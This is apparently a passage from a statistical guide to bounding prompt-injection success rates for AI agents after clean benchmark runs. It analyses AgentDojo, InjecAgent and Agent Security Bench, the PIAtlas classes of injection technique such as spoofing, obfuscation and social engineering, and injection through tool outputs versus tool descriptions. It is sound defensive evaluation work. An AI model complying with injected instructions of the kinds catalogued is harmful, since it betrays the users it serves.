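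Software defaults often cause confusion between one-sided and two-sided limits. The code that Bowyer and colleagues provide for a single model produces two-sided 95% intervals, so for 0 out of 100 it gives upper limits of 3.62% (exact), 3.70% (Wilson) and 3.59% (Bayesian). An evaluator can get the exact one-sided 95% limit from a two-sided routine by taking the upper end of a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side.

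### Cases of unequal difficulty

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that every case has the same success rate. The bound also holds for the average rate when independent cases differ in difficulty, because for a given average, the chance of seeing no successful injections is highest when all the rates are equal.

To see why, take two cases with success rates p₁ and p₂. The agent survives both with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If both cases had the average of the two rates instead, this probability would be higher by (p₁ − p₂)²/4, which is never negative. For the same reason, a square has a larger area than any other rectangle with the same perimeter. Levelling out the differences pair by pair across a whole benchmark raises the chance of a clean result at each step, until every case has the mean rate. For n independent cases with rates p₁ to pₙ, this gives

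(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − mean rate)^n

If the mean rate is above the bound, the right-hand side is below 5%, so the true chance of a clean test is also below 5%. The evaluator can therefore use the ordinary bound without knowing how difficulty varies.

In a test of 600 cases with a mean rate of 1%, the chance of a clean test depends on how the rate varies between cases. It is 0.24% if every case has a rate of 1%, 0.18% if 60 cases have a rate of 10% and the rest never succeed, and 0.02% if 12 cases have a rate of 50% and the rest never succeed. If the evaluator instead draws every case separately at random from a large population, as in a claim about further cases, each draw succeeds with a probability equal to the population's mean rate. The chance of a clean test is then exactly (1 − mean rate)^n, however the rates vary.

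A low bound on the mean does not rule out high success rates in individual cases. One clean run of a case gives an upper bound of 95% on that case's success rate. In the 600-case benchmark, six cases could each have a success rate of 39% and the rest zero, and the test would still come out clean about 5% of the time. The mean rate would be only 0.39%, below the bound of 0.5%, but an attacker who found one of those six cases would succeed on about two attempts in five.

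### Why correlation breaks the bound

Two cases with an average success rate of 50% show how unequal difficulty differs from correlation. If each succeeds half the time independently, both fail with probability 25%, as the formula predicts. If one always succeeds and the other never does, a clean result is impossible. If both always end the same way, with an equal chance of two successes or two failures, the probability of a clean result is 50%. Here, unequal difficulty makes a clean result less likely than the formula predicts, so the bound still holds, while correlation makes it more likely.

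The same thing happens on a larger scale when cases share a template. Suppose that one in every hundred templates the team might have written always works on the assistant, whatever the task and goal, and the others never do. A case chosen at random then has a 1% success rate. If the team had written a new template for each of its 600 cases, it would have had a 0.24% chance of seeing no successes. With 20 templates used 30 times each, it sees no successes whenever all 20 templates are harmless, which has a probability of 0.99^20, or 82%.

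The bound of 0.5% would be wrong in all of those clean tests, since the true rate is 1%. Kaur points out that any positive correlation within groups of prompts raises the chance of a clean result. The size of the error depends on the number of groups and how closely the outcomes within each one agree, neither of which can be determined from the number of cases.

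## Counting how many different attacks a benchmark contains

An evaluator has to look at how a benchmark's developers built the cases to find out how many groups it contains. The advertised size is usually the product of the lengths of a few short lists of user tasks, attacker goals and wordings. For claims about tasks, goals or wordings that aren't on those lists, the length of each list matters much more than the product.

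### How short lists become long benchmarks

For the first version of AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, spread over four simulated environments. Within each environment they paired every task with every goal, which gave 629 cases. Later versions have 949, and one longer list accounts for the whole increase:

| Environment | User tasks | Goals, first version | Cases | Goals, later versions | Cases |
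|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives the total only as "over 900". But the 14 Workspace goals fit the sample sizes in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which ran AgentDojo attacks on 13 models. For some models it used 45 Banking, 25 Slack, 35 Travel and 70 Workspace cases, which is five user tasks per environment multiplied by 9, 5, 7 and 14 goals respectively. Eight new goals therefore added 320 cases, increasing the total by about half, without any new user tasks or attack wording.

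The list of wordings was the shortest of all. When Debenedetti and colleagues compared ten models on the 629 cases, they used one template throughout, which they had chosen because it did well in preliminary experiments. They tried three other templates on GPT-4o only. (Their comparison of the four gives the main template a success rate of 57.7%, but this is probably a misprint for the 47.7% in two of their other tables. They write that picking the best of the four for each task adds about ten points, and the rate with that choice is 57.55%.)

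InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) gives the model a single tool result that already contains an attack. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 user cases with each of 62 attacker instructions. Every case is run in two forms, once with the attacker instruction alone and once with a fixed text added to it. If no attack succeeded in one of these forms, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.28% if all 1,054 cases counted as independent trials, but 16% if only the 17 user cases did.

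*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that sorts public injection datasets by how the attacks are built, counts 2,000 templates in Agent Security Bench, more than in any other benchmark it labels. But these templates contain only 400 tool names, which recur in different wrappers (the fixed text around the part that changes), so there are 2,000 / 400 = 5 wrappers. The tool name is part of the attacker's goal, not the template, so the benchmark really has only five templates. When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.15% if all 2,000 texts are independent and 45% if only the five wrappers are.

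### Five bounds from one clean run

Suppose an agent resists all 629 cases in the first version of AgentDojo, with the single template of the main comparison. The formula for a clean test gives five different upper bounds, depending on what the evaluator takes as the independent unit:

| Independent unit | Number | Upper bound | What the bound is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 629 | 0.48% | Fresh runs of the same cases |
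| User task | 97 | 3.0% | Other user tasks, same goals and wording |
| Attacker goal | 27 | 10.5% | Other goals, same wording |
| Environment | 4 | 53% | Other environments, same wording |
| Wording | 1 | 95% | Other wordings |

Each bound applies to a different success rate. A bank that wants to know whether customers' unusual requests would expose the agent to attack is generalizing over user tasks, so the lowest upper bound it can claim is 3.0%. That bound doesn't cover attack goals or wordings outside AgentDojo.

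The last row counts as only one trial of wording, because all 629 attacks use the same one. If half of all wordings succeed against an agent, one picked at random has a 50% chance of failing. If 90% succeed, it still has a 10% chance of failing. A run in which all 629 attacks fail therefore supports almost no claim about other wordings.

The wording was not picked at random. It was the strongest of four against GPT-4o, and an agent that resists a strong attack probably resists many weaker ones. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about attacks, not on the sample size. The wording has also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train agents against it, and those agents could still be vulnerable to other wordings.

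Most claims generalize over more than one list. Every AgentDojo environment has more user tasks than goals, so an evaluator who wants a bound for new tasks combined with new goals can pick 27 of the 629 cases so that no two share a task or a goal. If the tasks and goals are random draws, these 27 cases are independent, even if cases that do share a task or goal have similar outcomes. A clean run of all 629 cases includes a clean run of these 27, so its probability is at most (1 − p)^27, where p is the success rate for a new task with a new goal. The bound of 10.5% is therefore valid for tasks and goals together.

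In general, when a benchmark crosses its lists in this way, using the length of the shortest list that the claim generalizes over as the sample size gives a safe bound. This bound can be too cautious, because outcomes that share a goal are usually only partly alike, so the other 602 cases add some information.

Increasing the number of cases from 629 to 949 lowers the bound for new runs of the same cases from 0.48% to 0.32% and the bound for other goals from 10.5% to 8.2%. The bounds for user tasks, environments and wordings do not change.

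### When the sample misses every dangerous template

If only one template in a hundred is dangerous, the 20 templates in the invented benchmark will usually all be harmless. Suppose instead that one in every 20 templates always works on the office assistant and the rest never do, so the true success rate for a new template is 5%.

If 5% of templates are dangerous, a random draw of 20 contains one dangerous template on average. But it contains none with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, exactly one with probability 38%, and more than one with probability 26%. The number of successes in the 600 cases must be a multiple of 30, because a template that works at all works in all 30 of its cases.

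In the 36% of draws with no dangerous template, the team sees 600 failed attacks and calculates a per-case bound of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. More cases under each template would lower that bound but would not change the 36% chance of drawing no dangerous template.

With the total fixed at 600 cases, the result depends on how the team divides them:

| Templates | Cases per template | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 5% | Per-case bound | Per-template bound |
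|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | almost zero | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 3 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 30 | 36% | 0.5% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 120 | 77% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 600 | 95% | 0.5% | 95% |

The per-template bound is below the true rate of 5% only in the top three rows, where a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. With 20 templates or fewer, clean results are common, but the per-template bound is above the true rate.

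When all 600 attacks fail, the right starting assumption is that each template either always works or never works, because the failures give no evidence about how similar the results under a successful template would have been. This assumption is the extreme case. A real template might succeed with some goals and fail with others, which would make it easier to catch.

### Which kinds of attack the templates cover

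Counting templates is not enough if they all rely on the same trick. PIAtlas, the classification by Damianakis and Psounis, divides injections into six classes according to what the attacker changes to make the model comply:

- Instruction manipulation works on the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
- Structural spoofing imitates a trusted format, so that the text seems to come from the system or the user.
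- Obfuscation encodes, translates or rewords the instruction.
- Social engineering gives a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority.
- Scenario framing puts the model in a role or an invented situation.
- Output coercion dictates the form of the answer.

One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. One of the two researchers also labeled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels closely matched.

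Nearly every template manipulates the instruction, so the useful comparison is in the other five classes. The table gives the share of templates in each class for three agent benchmarks, for BrowseSafe (injections aimed at AI browsers) and for CyberSecEval (a general security test suite for language models):

| Source | Templates | Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
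|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33% | 5% | 82% | 51% | 5% |
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35% | 5% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 76% | 69% | 67% | 4% | 12% |

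Agent Security Bench has 2,000 templates but covers two of the six classes, while CyberSecEval covers all six with 154. AgentDojo's code now contains 36 templates, but at least 30 of them combine spoofing with social engineering, as the template in the main comparison does. If all 36 were independent and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate of other templates would be 8.0%. Counting those 30 as one leaves seven templates and raises the bound to 35%.

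#### What the clusters add

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program could find such families without the labels. They removed the attacker's request from each template, used a language model to convert the remaining text into a list of numbers, and grouped similar lists into ten clusters. The 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench filled three clusters, of 800, 800 and 400. All three contained the same 400 tool names and differed only in the techniques in the wrappers. InjecAgent was the only major source of another cluster, with 104 templates.

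This supports counting wrappers instead of texts in Agent Security Bench, but it doesn't show that each cluster is an independent trial. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks. For two templates picked at random, the figure was 15%. The clusters therefore evidently also reflect each benchmark's phrasing. Damianakis and Psounis also compared texts, not agents' reactions to them, so two templates in one cluster might still succeed against different agents.

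#### Curated templates and competition attacks

The last two rows of the table differ most in obfuscation, which appears in 5% of benchmark templates and 69% of competition templates. The competition attackers could see how the defences responded and change their next attempt, whereas benchmark developers mostly wrote their templates in advance.

Part of the contrast comes from the counting problem. Agent Security Bench supplies 43% of the benchmark templates and has almost no obfuscation or social engineering, so its five wrappers lower both averages. Without it, about 9% of the remaining 2,663 templates use obfuscation and about 52% use social engineering. The obfuscation gap remains very large, but the social engineering gap shrinks from 67% versus 29% to 67% versus 52%.

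The comparison also describes what attackers tried rather than what worked, because only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject succeeded. It rests on a single competition, and attackers facing another system might have preferred other classes of attack.

A missing class is a worse problem for the upper bound than a small sample. Suppose a share s of the attacks that a claim covers belongs to classes the benchmark doesn't contain, and the upper bound for the classes it does contain is b. The success rate over all the attacks could then be as high as s + (1 − s) × b. If 69% of attacks use obfuscation, as in the competition sample, and the benchmark has none, a bound of 0.5% on the other attacks becomes 69.2% for all attacks. Adding templates from classes already in the benchmark would lower b but leave s unchanged. Damianakis and Psounis therefore recommend that a benchmark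 include several distinct templates from every class, along with attacks from people who could adapt to a defence.

### Where the attack enters the agent

In AgentDojo, the attack text sits in data that tools return, such as an email or a web page. An attacker who controls a tool could instead put it in the tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding which tool to call. Sakib and colleagues placed the same text in one location or the other while keeping the user task, the goal and the success check unchanged.

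GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs. If those were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.74%. When the same attacks arrived through tool descriptions, 107 (27%) succeeded. The bound could be correct for attacks through tool outputs, but a reader who applied it to prompt injection in general would underestimate the success rate through tool descriptions by a factor of about 36.

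The effect doesn't always go in this direction. Averaged over the four environments, the success rate against Gemini-3-Flash was 8.8% through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, but against GPT-4.1 it was 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order when the location changed. An evaluator who tested only one location could therefore easily pick the less robust of two models for an agent exposed to attacks through the other location.

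For most models, testing only tool outputs understated the success rate slightly. The higher of a model's two rates exceeded its rate for tool outputs by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, the only models with average rates below 10% through tool outputs, had by far the largest gaps between the two rates. Two models are too few for a general rule, but an evaluator looking for low success rates would have selected these two.

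A defence can also work against injections through one channel but not another. On three models in the Banking environment, repeating the user's request after each tool call lowered the success rate of injections through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. The success rate of injections through tool descriptions was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it.

Given these results, an evaluator also has to count attack locations. A benchmark that uses only tool outputs has one location, so its bound for a claim about other locations is 95%, just as it is for a single wording. The study has two locations and one main family of attack texts, so it can't settle how agents would respond to other attacks, such as text in images.

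Sakib and colleagues also give a reason not to treat the four environments as fully separate evidence. They used three environments to predict which location would be riskier for a model in the fourth, and the prediction was right in 77% of 52 trials (95% interval 60% to 92%). Models differed even more in which attacker goals succeeded than in which location was riskier. An evaluator who can vary only a few things should therefore still vary attacker goals, even though wordings and locations also matter.

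### Listing shared factors and merging near-duplicates

A team can find its independent units before it runs any attack:

1. List everything that two cases could have in common. This includes the template, attacker goal, user task, environment and location of the attack, but also the language and the person or model that wrote the templates.
2. Count the distinct values of each factor.
3. Mark the factors over which the claim generalizes.
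4. Take the attacker's goal out of each attack text, replace names of people, tools and models with placeholders, and merge templates that are now identical.
5. Read the templates that remain and merge those that use the same trick in different words.
6. Use the shortest marked list for a cautious bound.

Suppose the 30 cases under each template in the invented benchmark are the same 30 scenarios, built from five user tasks, three attacker goals and two places of injection. For a claim about untried templates alone, the team has 20 units and a bound of 13.9%. If the claim also covers untried goals, the shortest marked list is the attacker goals, with three entries, and the bound rises to 63%. The number of goals then limits the bound, even if the team spent weeks on the wording of the templates.

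Replacing the names matters because exact matching misses most near-duplicates. Damianakis and Psounis separated requests from templates where possible, then removed exact duplicates from their collection. Agent Security Bench still had 2,000 entries because each tool name made the text slightly different. They left LLMail-Inject out of their benchmark totals because its near-duplicates would have dominated the frequencies.

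#### How similar is too similar

The fifth step can't be reduced to a rule. Almost every injection tells the model to do something it shouldn't, and a description that broad would make all the templates count as one attack. PIAtlas has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and the 4,663 benchmark templates carry 631 different combinations of classes and techniques. If all 4,663 failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.06% counting each template as a unit and 0.47% counting each combination.

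The team should merge two templates if an agent that resists one would almost certainly resist the other, because the second failed attack then adds little evidence. Translations of a template are hard to judge this way. A model might ignore the English version because of its training but follow the same request in a language that its training hardly covered.

Small changes in an attack's wording can greatly affect its success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues varied how their main template addressed the model and signed off as the user. The template succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o when it used neutral terms for both, compared with 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user and 23.7% when it used the wrong name for the model.

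The large differences in success rate don't show that the versions are separate attacks, because the weaker versions may have succeeded only in cases where the neutral one also did. If so, an agent that resisted the neutral version would resist the others too, and testing them would add nothing to a clean result. To find out, the team would have to compare outcomes case by case on an agent that some of the attacks succeed against.

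A test in which no attack succeeds can't show which templates count as the same attack, because every template has the same outcome. The team therefore has to group templates by their texts or by earlier results on other agents, and it should do so before the test. A team that groups them after seeing no successes can always find a reason to count similar templates separately, and each extra group lowers the upper confidence bound on the success rate.

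If two groupings are defensible, the team can calculate a bound for each. Suppose five of its 20 templates are the same message with different sender names, and another four are one template in four languages. Counting all 20 separately gives a bound of 13.9%. Merging only the five messages leaves 16 units and a bound of 17.1%, and merging the translations as well leaves 13 units and a bound of 20.6%.

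## Calculating the bound when cases share a template

The office assistant's upper bound is 0.5% if all 600 cases are independent trials and 13.9% if only the 20 templates are. Outcomes under the same template are probably correlated, but not perfectly, so the team needs a measure of that correlation to calculate a bound between these two figures.

### Correlation, design effect and effective sample size

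The usual measure is the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ (rho). A cluster here is the set of cases that share a template. If p is the success rate and P(both) is the probability that two randomly chosen cases from the same cluster both succeed, then

ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If the two outcomes are unrelated, P(both) is p² and ρ is 0. If they always agree, P(both) is p and ρ is 1.

Suppose the team runs its 600 cases on an older version of the assistant. Two of the 20 templates succeed in 15 of their 30 cases each, and the other 18 never succeed, so the success rate is 5%. A random pair of cases that share a template has a 1/10 chance of coming from one of the two successful templates, and both cases then succeed with probability 15/30 × 14/29, or 24.1%. P(both) is therefore 2.4%, compared with 0.25% for unrelated cases, and ρ is about 0.46. If one attack succeeds, another with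 the same template has a 48% chance of succeeding, instead of 5%.

Correlation makes the measured rate less precise. In a cluster of m independent cases, the number of successes has variance m × p(1 − p). With correlation, each case also contributes ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the other m − 1 cases in its cluster. The total variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

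Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when many cases share each template. With 30 cases per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so 600 cases have an effective sample size of 154. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is 39.

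If clusters differ in size, m should be a mean that gives large clusters more weight, not the simple average. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026), a paper on estimating cutoffs from grouped data, uses the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of cases. Suppose the team had used one template for 220 cases and each of the other 19 templates for 20 cases. The average is still 30, but the weighted mean is 93. At ρ = 0.1, using the weighted mean lowers the effective sample size from 154 to 59.

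### Why a clean test can't supply the correlation

When some attacks succeed, the team can estimate ρ from the results, as with the older assistant. When none succeed, the estimates of p and P(both) are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. If the true success rate is 0%, no attack will succeed whatever the value of ρ, so the result provides no evidence about ρ.

If the true rate is above zero, a clean result is more likely when the correlation is high. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of no successes in the 600 cases is 0.2% if ρ = 0 and 82% if ρ = 1. An evaluator who assumes a low correlation because the data don't contradict it is therefore choosing the assumption that makes the clean result less likely.

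The correlation has to come from elsewhere. The team can estimate it by running the same cases on a more vulnerable agent, or on its own agent with the defences switched off, but either estimate describes a different agent. The team can also calculate the bound for a range of correlations without estimating one.

#### How hardening can change the correlation

One can model hardening an agent as raising a threshold, where each attack has a strength score and succeeds if its score is above the threshold. Noonan shows that the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes depends on the threshold, even when the scores don't change.

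In his example, the scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.6 within each group. The correlation between outcomes is about 0.32 when 10% of scores are above the threshold, about 0.27 when 5% are, and about 0.18 when 1% are. If injection attacks behaved this way, a correlation estimated from an agent with a 10% attack success rate would be too high for a hardened agent with a 1% rate. Using it would be cautious, because it gives an effective sample size of 58 instead of 97 at 30 cases per template.

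The correlation can also rise as successes become rarer. Noonan constructs pairs of scores that are equally likely to be identical or mirror images of each other. His formula gives an outcome correlation of 0.44 when 10% of scores are above the threshold and 0.49 when 1% are.

Hardening can also be selective. Suppose that each of 20 templates succeeds in 40% of cases against an undefended agent, so ρ is 0. The developer then trains the agent until it ignores 19 of the templates, while the last one still succeeds 40% of the time. The success rate falls to 2%, but ρ rises to 0.39. An evaluator who used the correlation from the undefended run would treat the 600 cases as independent, even though all the remaining successes come from one template.

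The team should also calculate ρ from the yes-or-no outcomes it counts as successes, not from a judge's severity scores. On a set of 11,873 reading questions, Noonan found a correlation of −0.003 between a model's raw scores on questions about the same paragraph, but 0.064 when each score was recorded only as in the top tenth or not. With hundreds of cases per template, that difference would matter a great deal.

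### Correlations measured in real evaluations

Published values come mostly from outside security. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether language models with web search name a particular person when a user asks for an estate agent, a car seller or an insurance broker. The study ran each of 120 prompts five times on each of four models, for 20 calls per prompt and 2,400 in all. Calls with the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

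*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher value. The benchmark tests whether language models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment, but it is built similarly to an injection benchmark. A program generated 5,180 of its multiple-choice questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule. The reported correlation within a rule, averaged over 30 models, is 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

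That correlation is probably too high. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a correlation of 0.9 requires accuracy to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 0.41, with the model getting nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for almost every rule. De Silva and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.222. They also find that confidence intervals calculated from whole rules are 3.2 times as wide as those calculated from single questions, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and a correlation of about 0.2. The 0.896 figure may measure the reliability of a rule's average over its 44 questions, which a correlation of about 0.16 between single questions would produce. The effective sample size would then be at least 500, which is still only a tenth of the number of questions.

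Prompt injection evaluators tend to publish success rates by task or template but not the correlation, which readers can estimate roughly from the spread of the rates. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 user tasks for command-line agents with 56 attacks and ran the compatible combinations on 19 models. The average success rate by task ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task.

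The variation among the 40 task rates implies a correlation of about 0.12 between runs that share a user task. Some of that variation arises because not every attack fits every task, so the tasks faced different mixtures of attacks. Averaging over models also hides weaknesses that a single model has on particular tasks, so the correlation for one agent could be higher. Even at 0.12, the 26,220 undefended runs give only about as much information as 330 independent runs for a claim about other user tasks, because each task accounts for about 650 runs.

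The best evidence about shared templates is the 2024 AgentDojo comparison on GPT-4o, in which one attack template succeeded far more often than the other three. The four rates imply a correlation of about 0.3 or 0.4 between the outcomes of cases that share a template, depending on which of the two printed figures for the strongest template is right. An estimate from four templates is very uncertain, especially when one accounts for nearly all the variation, but it gives no support for treating cases with the same template as independent.

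### Four ways to bound the success rate

A team with a correlation or a range of correlations can choose among several methods. The first doesn't need a correlation.

#### Counting templates instead of cases

The simplest method, which gives the 13.9% bound, treats each template as a single trial that succeeds if any of its 30 cases succeeds.

Strictly, this is a bound on the probability q that a new template succeeds at least once in 30 cases. The team wants a bound on p, the success rate of a single case with a new template. But if the first of a template's 30 cases succeeds, at least one of the 30 has succeeded, so q can't be smaller than p. When cases with the same template are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this becomes

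p ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^m

The inequality holds for every template, so it also holds for the average over templates. An upper bound on q is therefore an upper bound on p. The argument holds for any correlation within templates and requires only that the templates are independent draws.

The method is often too cautious because p can be far below q. If all the cases were independent, a success rate of only 0.5% per case would give a template a 13.9% chance of at least one success in 30. The 0.5% and 13.9% bounds on p therefore both follow from the same 13.9% bound on q, and they differ only in the correlation assumed when converting q into p.

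The conversion needs one number, the share of a template's cases that succeed when at least one does:

p = q × (average share of successful cases in a template with any success)

If a template that works at all succeeds in all 30 of its cases, the share is 100% and the bound on p is 13.9%. If it succeeds in only three of the 30 on average, the share is 10% and the bound is 1.4%.

#### Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula

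The survey statisticians Korn and Graubard proposed a method for rare events in clustered samples: replace the number of cases in the exact (Clopper–Pearson) formula with the effective sample size. They estimate the design effect from the survey data, which is impossible after a clean test, so the team has to supply ρ itself. With no successes, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n_eff), where n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

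For the 600 cases, this gives a bound of 1.9% at ρ = 0.1 and 7.4% at ρ = 0.5. At the correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 from the four AgentDojo templates, the bounds are 4.7% and 6.1%.

The method is easy to use and exact at the two extremes, giving a bound of 0.5% at ρ = 0 and 13.9% at ρ = 1. It is an approximation in between because the design effect describes the variance of the success rate, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no successes, which can differ between patterns of success with the same variance.

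#### The beta-binomial model

A beta-binomial model describes the whole pattern. Each template has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ (the success rate that the team wants to bound). Given the template's rate, its cases are independent. The spread of the beta distribution determines the correlation. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that a template has no successes in m cases is the product

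(1 − μs/s) × (1 − μs/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − μs/(s + m − 1))

At ρ = 0.5, s is 1 and the product simplifies to (1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/30). Each factor is the chance that the next case fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors approach 1 because every failure makes it more likely that the template is harmless.

For 20 templates, the team raises the product to the power of 20 and finds the μ at which the result is 5%. The bound is 1.1% at ρ = 0.1 and 3.7% at ρ = 0.5, about half of what the effective sample size gives:

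| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound | Highest bound for any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.54% |
| 0.1 | 154 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 88 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 12.7% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two methods differ in how many cases succeed when a template works. At ρ = 0.5, the bound from the effective sample size corresponds to about 16 successes in a template's 30 cases, given at least one. In the beta-binomial model, the average is 8, but the number varies widely, with some templates succeeding once or twice and others nearly every time. Templates with many successes contain most of the pairs of cases that both succeed, so they keep the correlation at 0.5. Those with few successes hardly affect it, but each still gives the test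 a chance to find a success.

For a given success rate, the beta distribution therefore spreads the successes over more templates, which makes a clean result less likely and lowers the bound. If every template instead had a success rate of either zero or 54%, the correlation could also be 0.5, but the bound would be 7.5%.

The bounds in the last column of the table are valid for every pattern with the given correlation. They use the fact that, if X is the number of successes under one template, the probability that X is at least 1 can't be smaller than the square of the average of X, divided by the average of X². Both averages follow from p and ρ. The bound at ρ = 0 is slightly above 0.50% because every pair of outcomes can be uncorrelated without all the outcomes being independent. With 20 templates, the bound from the effective sample size is close to this worst-case bound, while the beta-binomial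 bound can be half as large.

Which pattern is more realistic depends on the agent. On GPT-4o, the three weak AgentDojo templates had low but nonzero success rates, which looks more like a beta distribution than a split between working and harmless templates. But GPT-4o was a vulnerable agent, and training an agent against particular wordings could easily produce such a split. An evaluator who has seen no successes can't check the shape of the distribution, so using the lower beta-binomial bound requires justification from outside the test.

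#### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The beta-binomial bounds treat the correlation ρ as known. A hierarchical Bayesian model instead puts prior distributions on both ρ and the mean success rate μ. The clean result updates both distributions, giving a single upper limit that accounts for the uncertainty about ρ. The model is hierarchical because one distribution describes the cases within a template and another describes how templates differ.

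This looks like a way round the missing correlation, but the priors largely decide the answer. Three choices give these limits for the same 600 failed attacks, using the beta-binomial model for the cases:

| Prior for the mean success rate | Prior for ρ | 95% upper limit before the test | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | 95% | 1.2% |
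| Uniform from 0% to 100% | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 95% | about 8% |
| Concentrated near zero, with a mean of 1% | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the largest correlation that the analyst considers possible, yet their limits differ by a factor of more than six. In the third row, the prior alone gives a limit of 3.0%, and the 600 cases lower it only to 1.9%. That prior for the mean rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which has the same effect on an ordinary binomial test as 99 clean independent cases.

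When both priors are uniform, the clean result appears to provide information about the correlation, raising the mean of ρ from 0.5 to about 0.7. This happens because the uniform prior on the success rate gives substantial weight to high rates, at which a clean result is very unlikely unless the correlation is also high. A prior that favours low success rates produces a smaller shift from the same data.

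Hierarchical models are much more useful when the prior for ρ comes from data. A team with results for the same templates on several earlier agents can fit the model to all the results and use the variation between agents to estimate how much the correlation might change. The limit then depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the earlier ones, which other people can at least examine.

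A team without such data can report the 13.9% bound, which doesn't depend on an assumed correlation, and give smaller bounds only if it also states the correlation it assumes. At ρ = 0.1, a bound of about 2% holds for practically any pattern of success. The 1.1% bound also requires assuming the beta distribution.

### Why clustered standard errors and the bootstrap collapse at zero

Many evaluators already adjust for clusters with methods that work well for ordinary benchmark scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations. The calculation subtracts the overall mean from every outcome and adds up the differences within each cluster. It then squares these totals, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of cases. If outcomes in a cluster tend to agree, their differences add up instead of cancelling,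 and the standard error grows.

When all 600 attacks fail, every outcome equals the mean, so the standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. The ordinary normal approximation fails in the same way. Adjusting for clusters can't fix this, because the adjustment multiplies a variance already estimated as zero.

The cluster bootstrap doesn't use a normal approximation, but its interval also has zero width when no attack succeeds. The method draws 20 templates at random, with replacement, from the 20 in the test, calculates the success rate of the new sample, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval contains the middle 95% of those rates. None of the tested templates ever succeeded, so every rate is zero. The bootstrap resamples only the templates that the team tested, so it can't account for others that might succeed.

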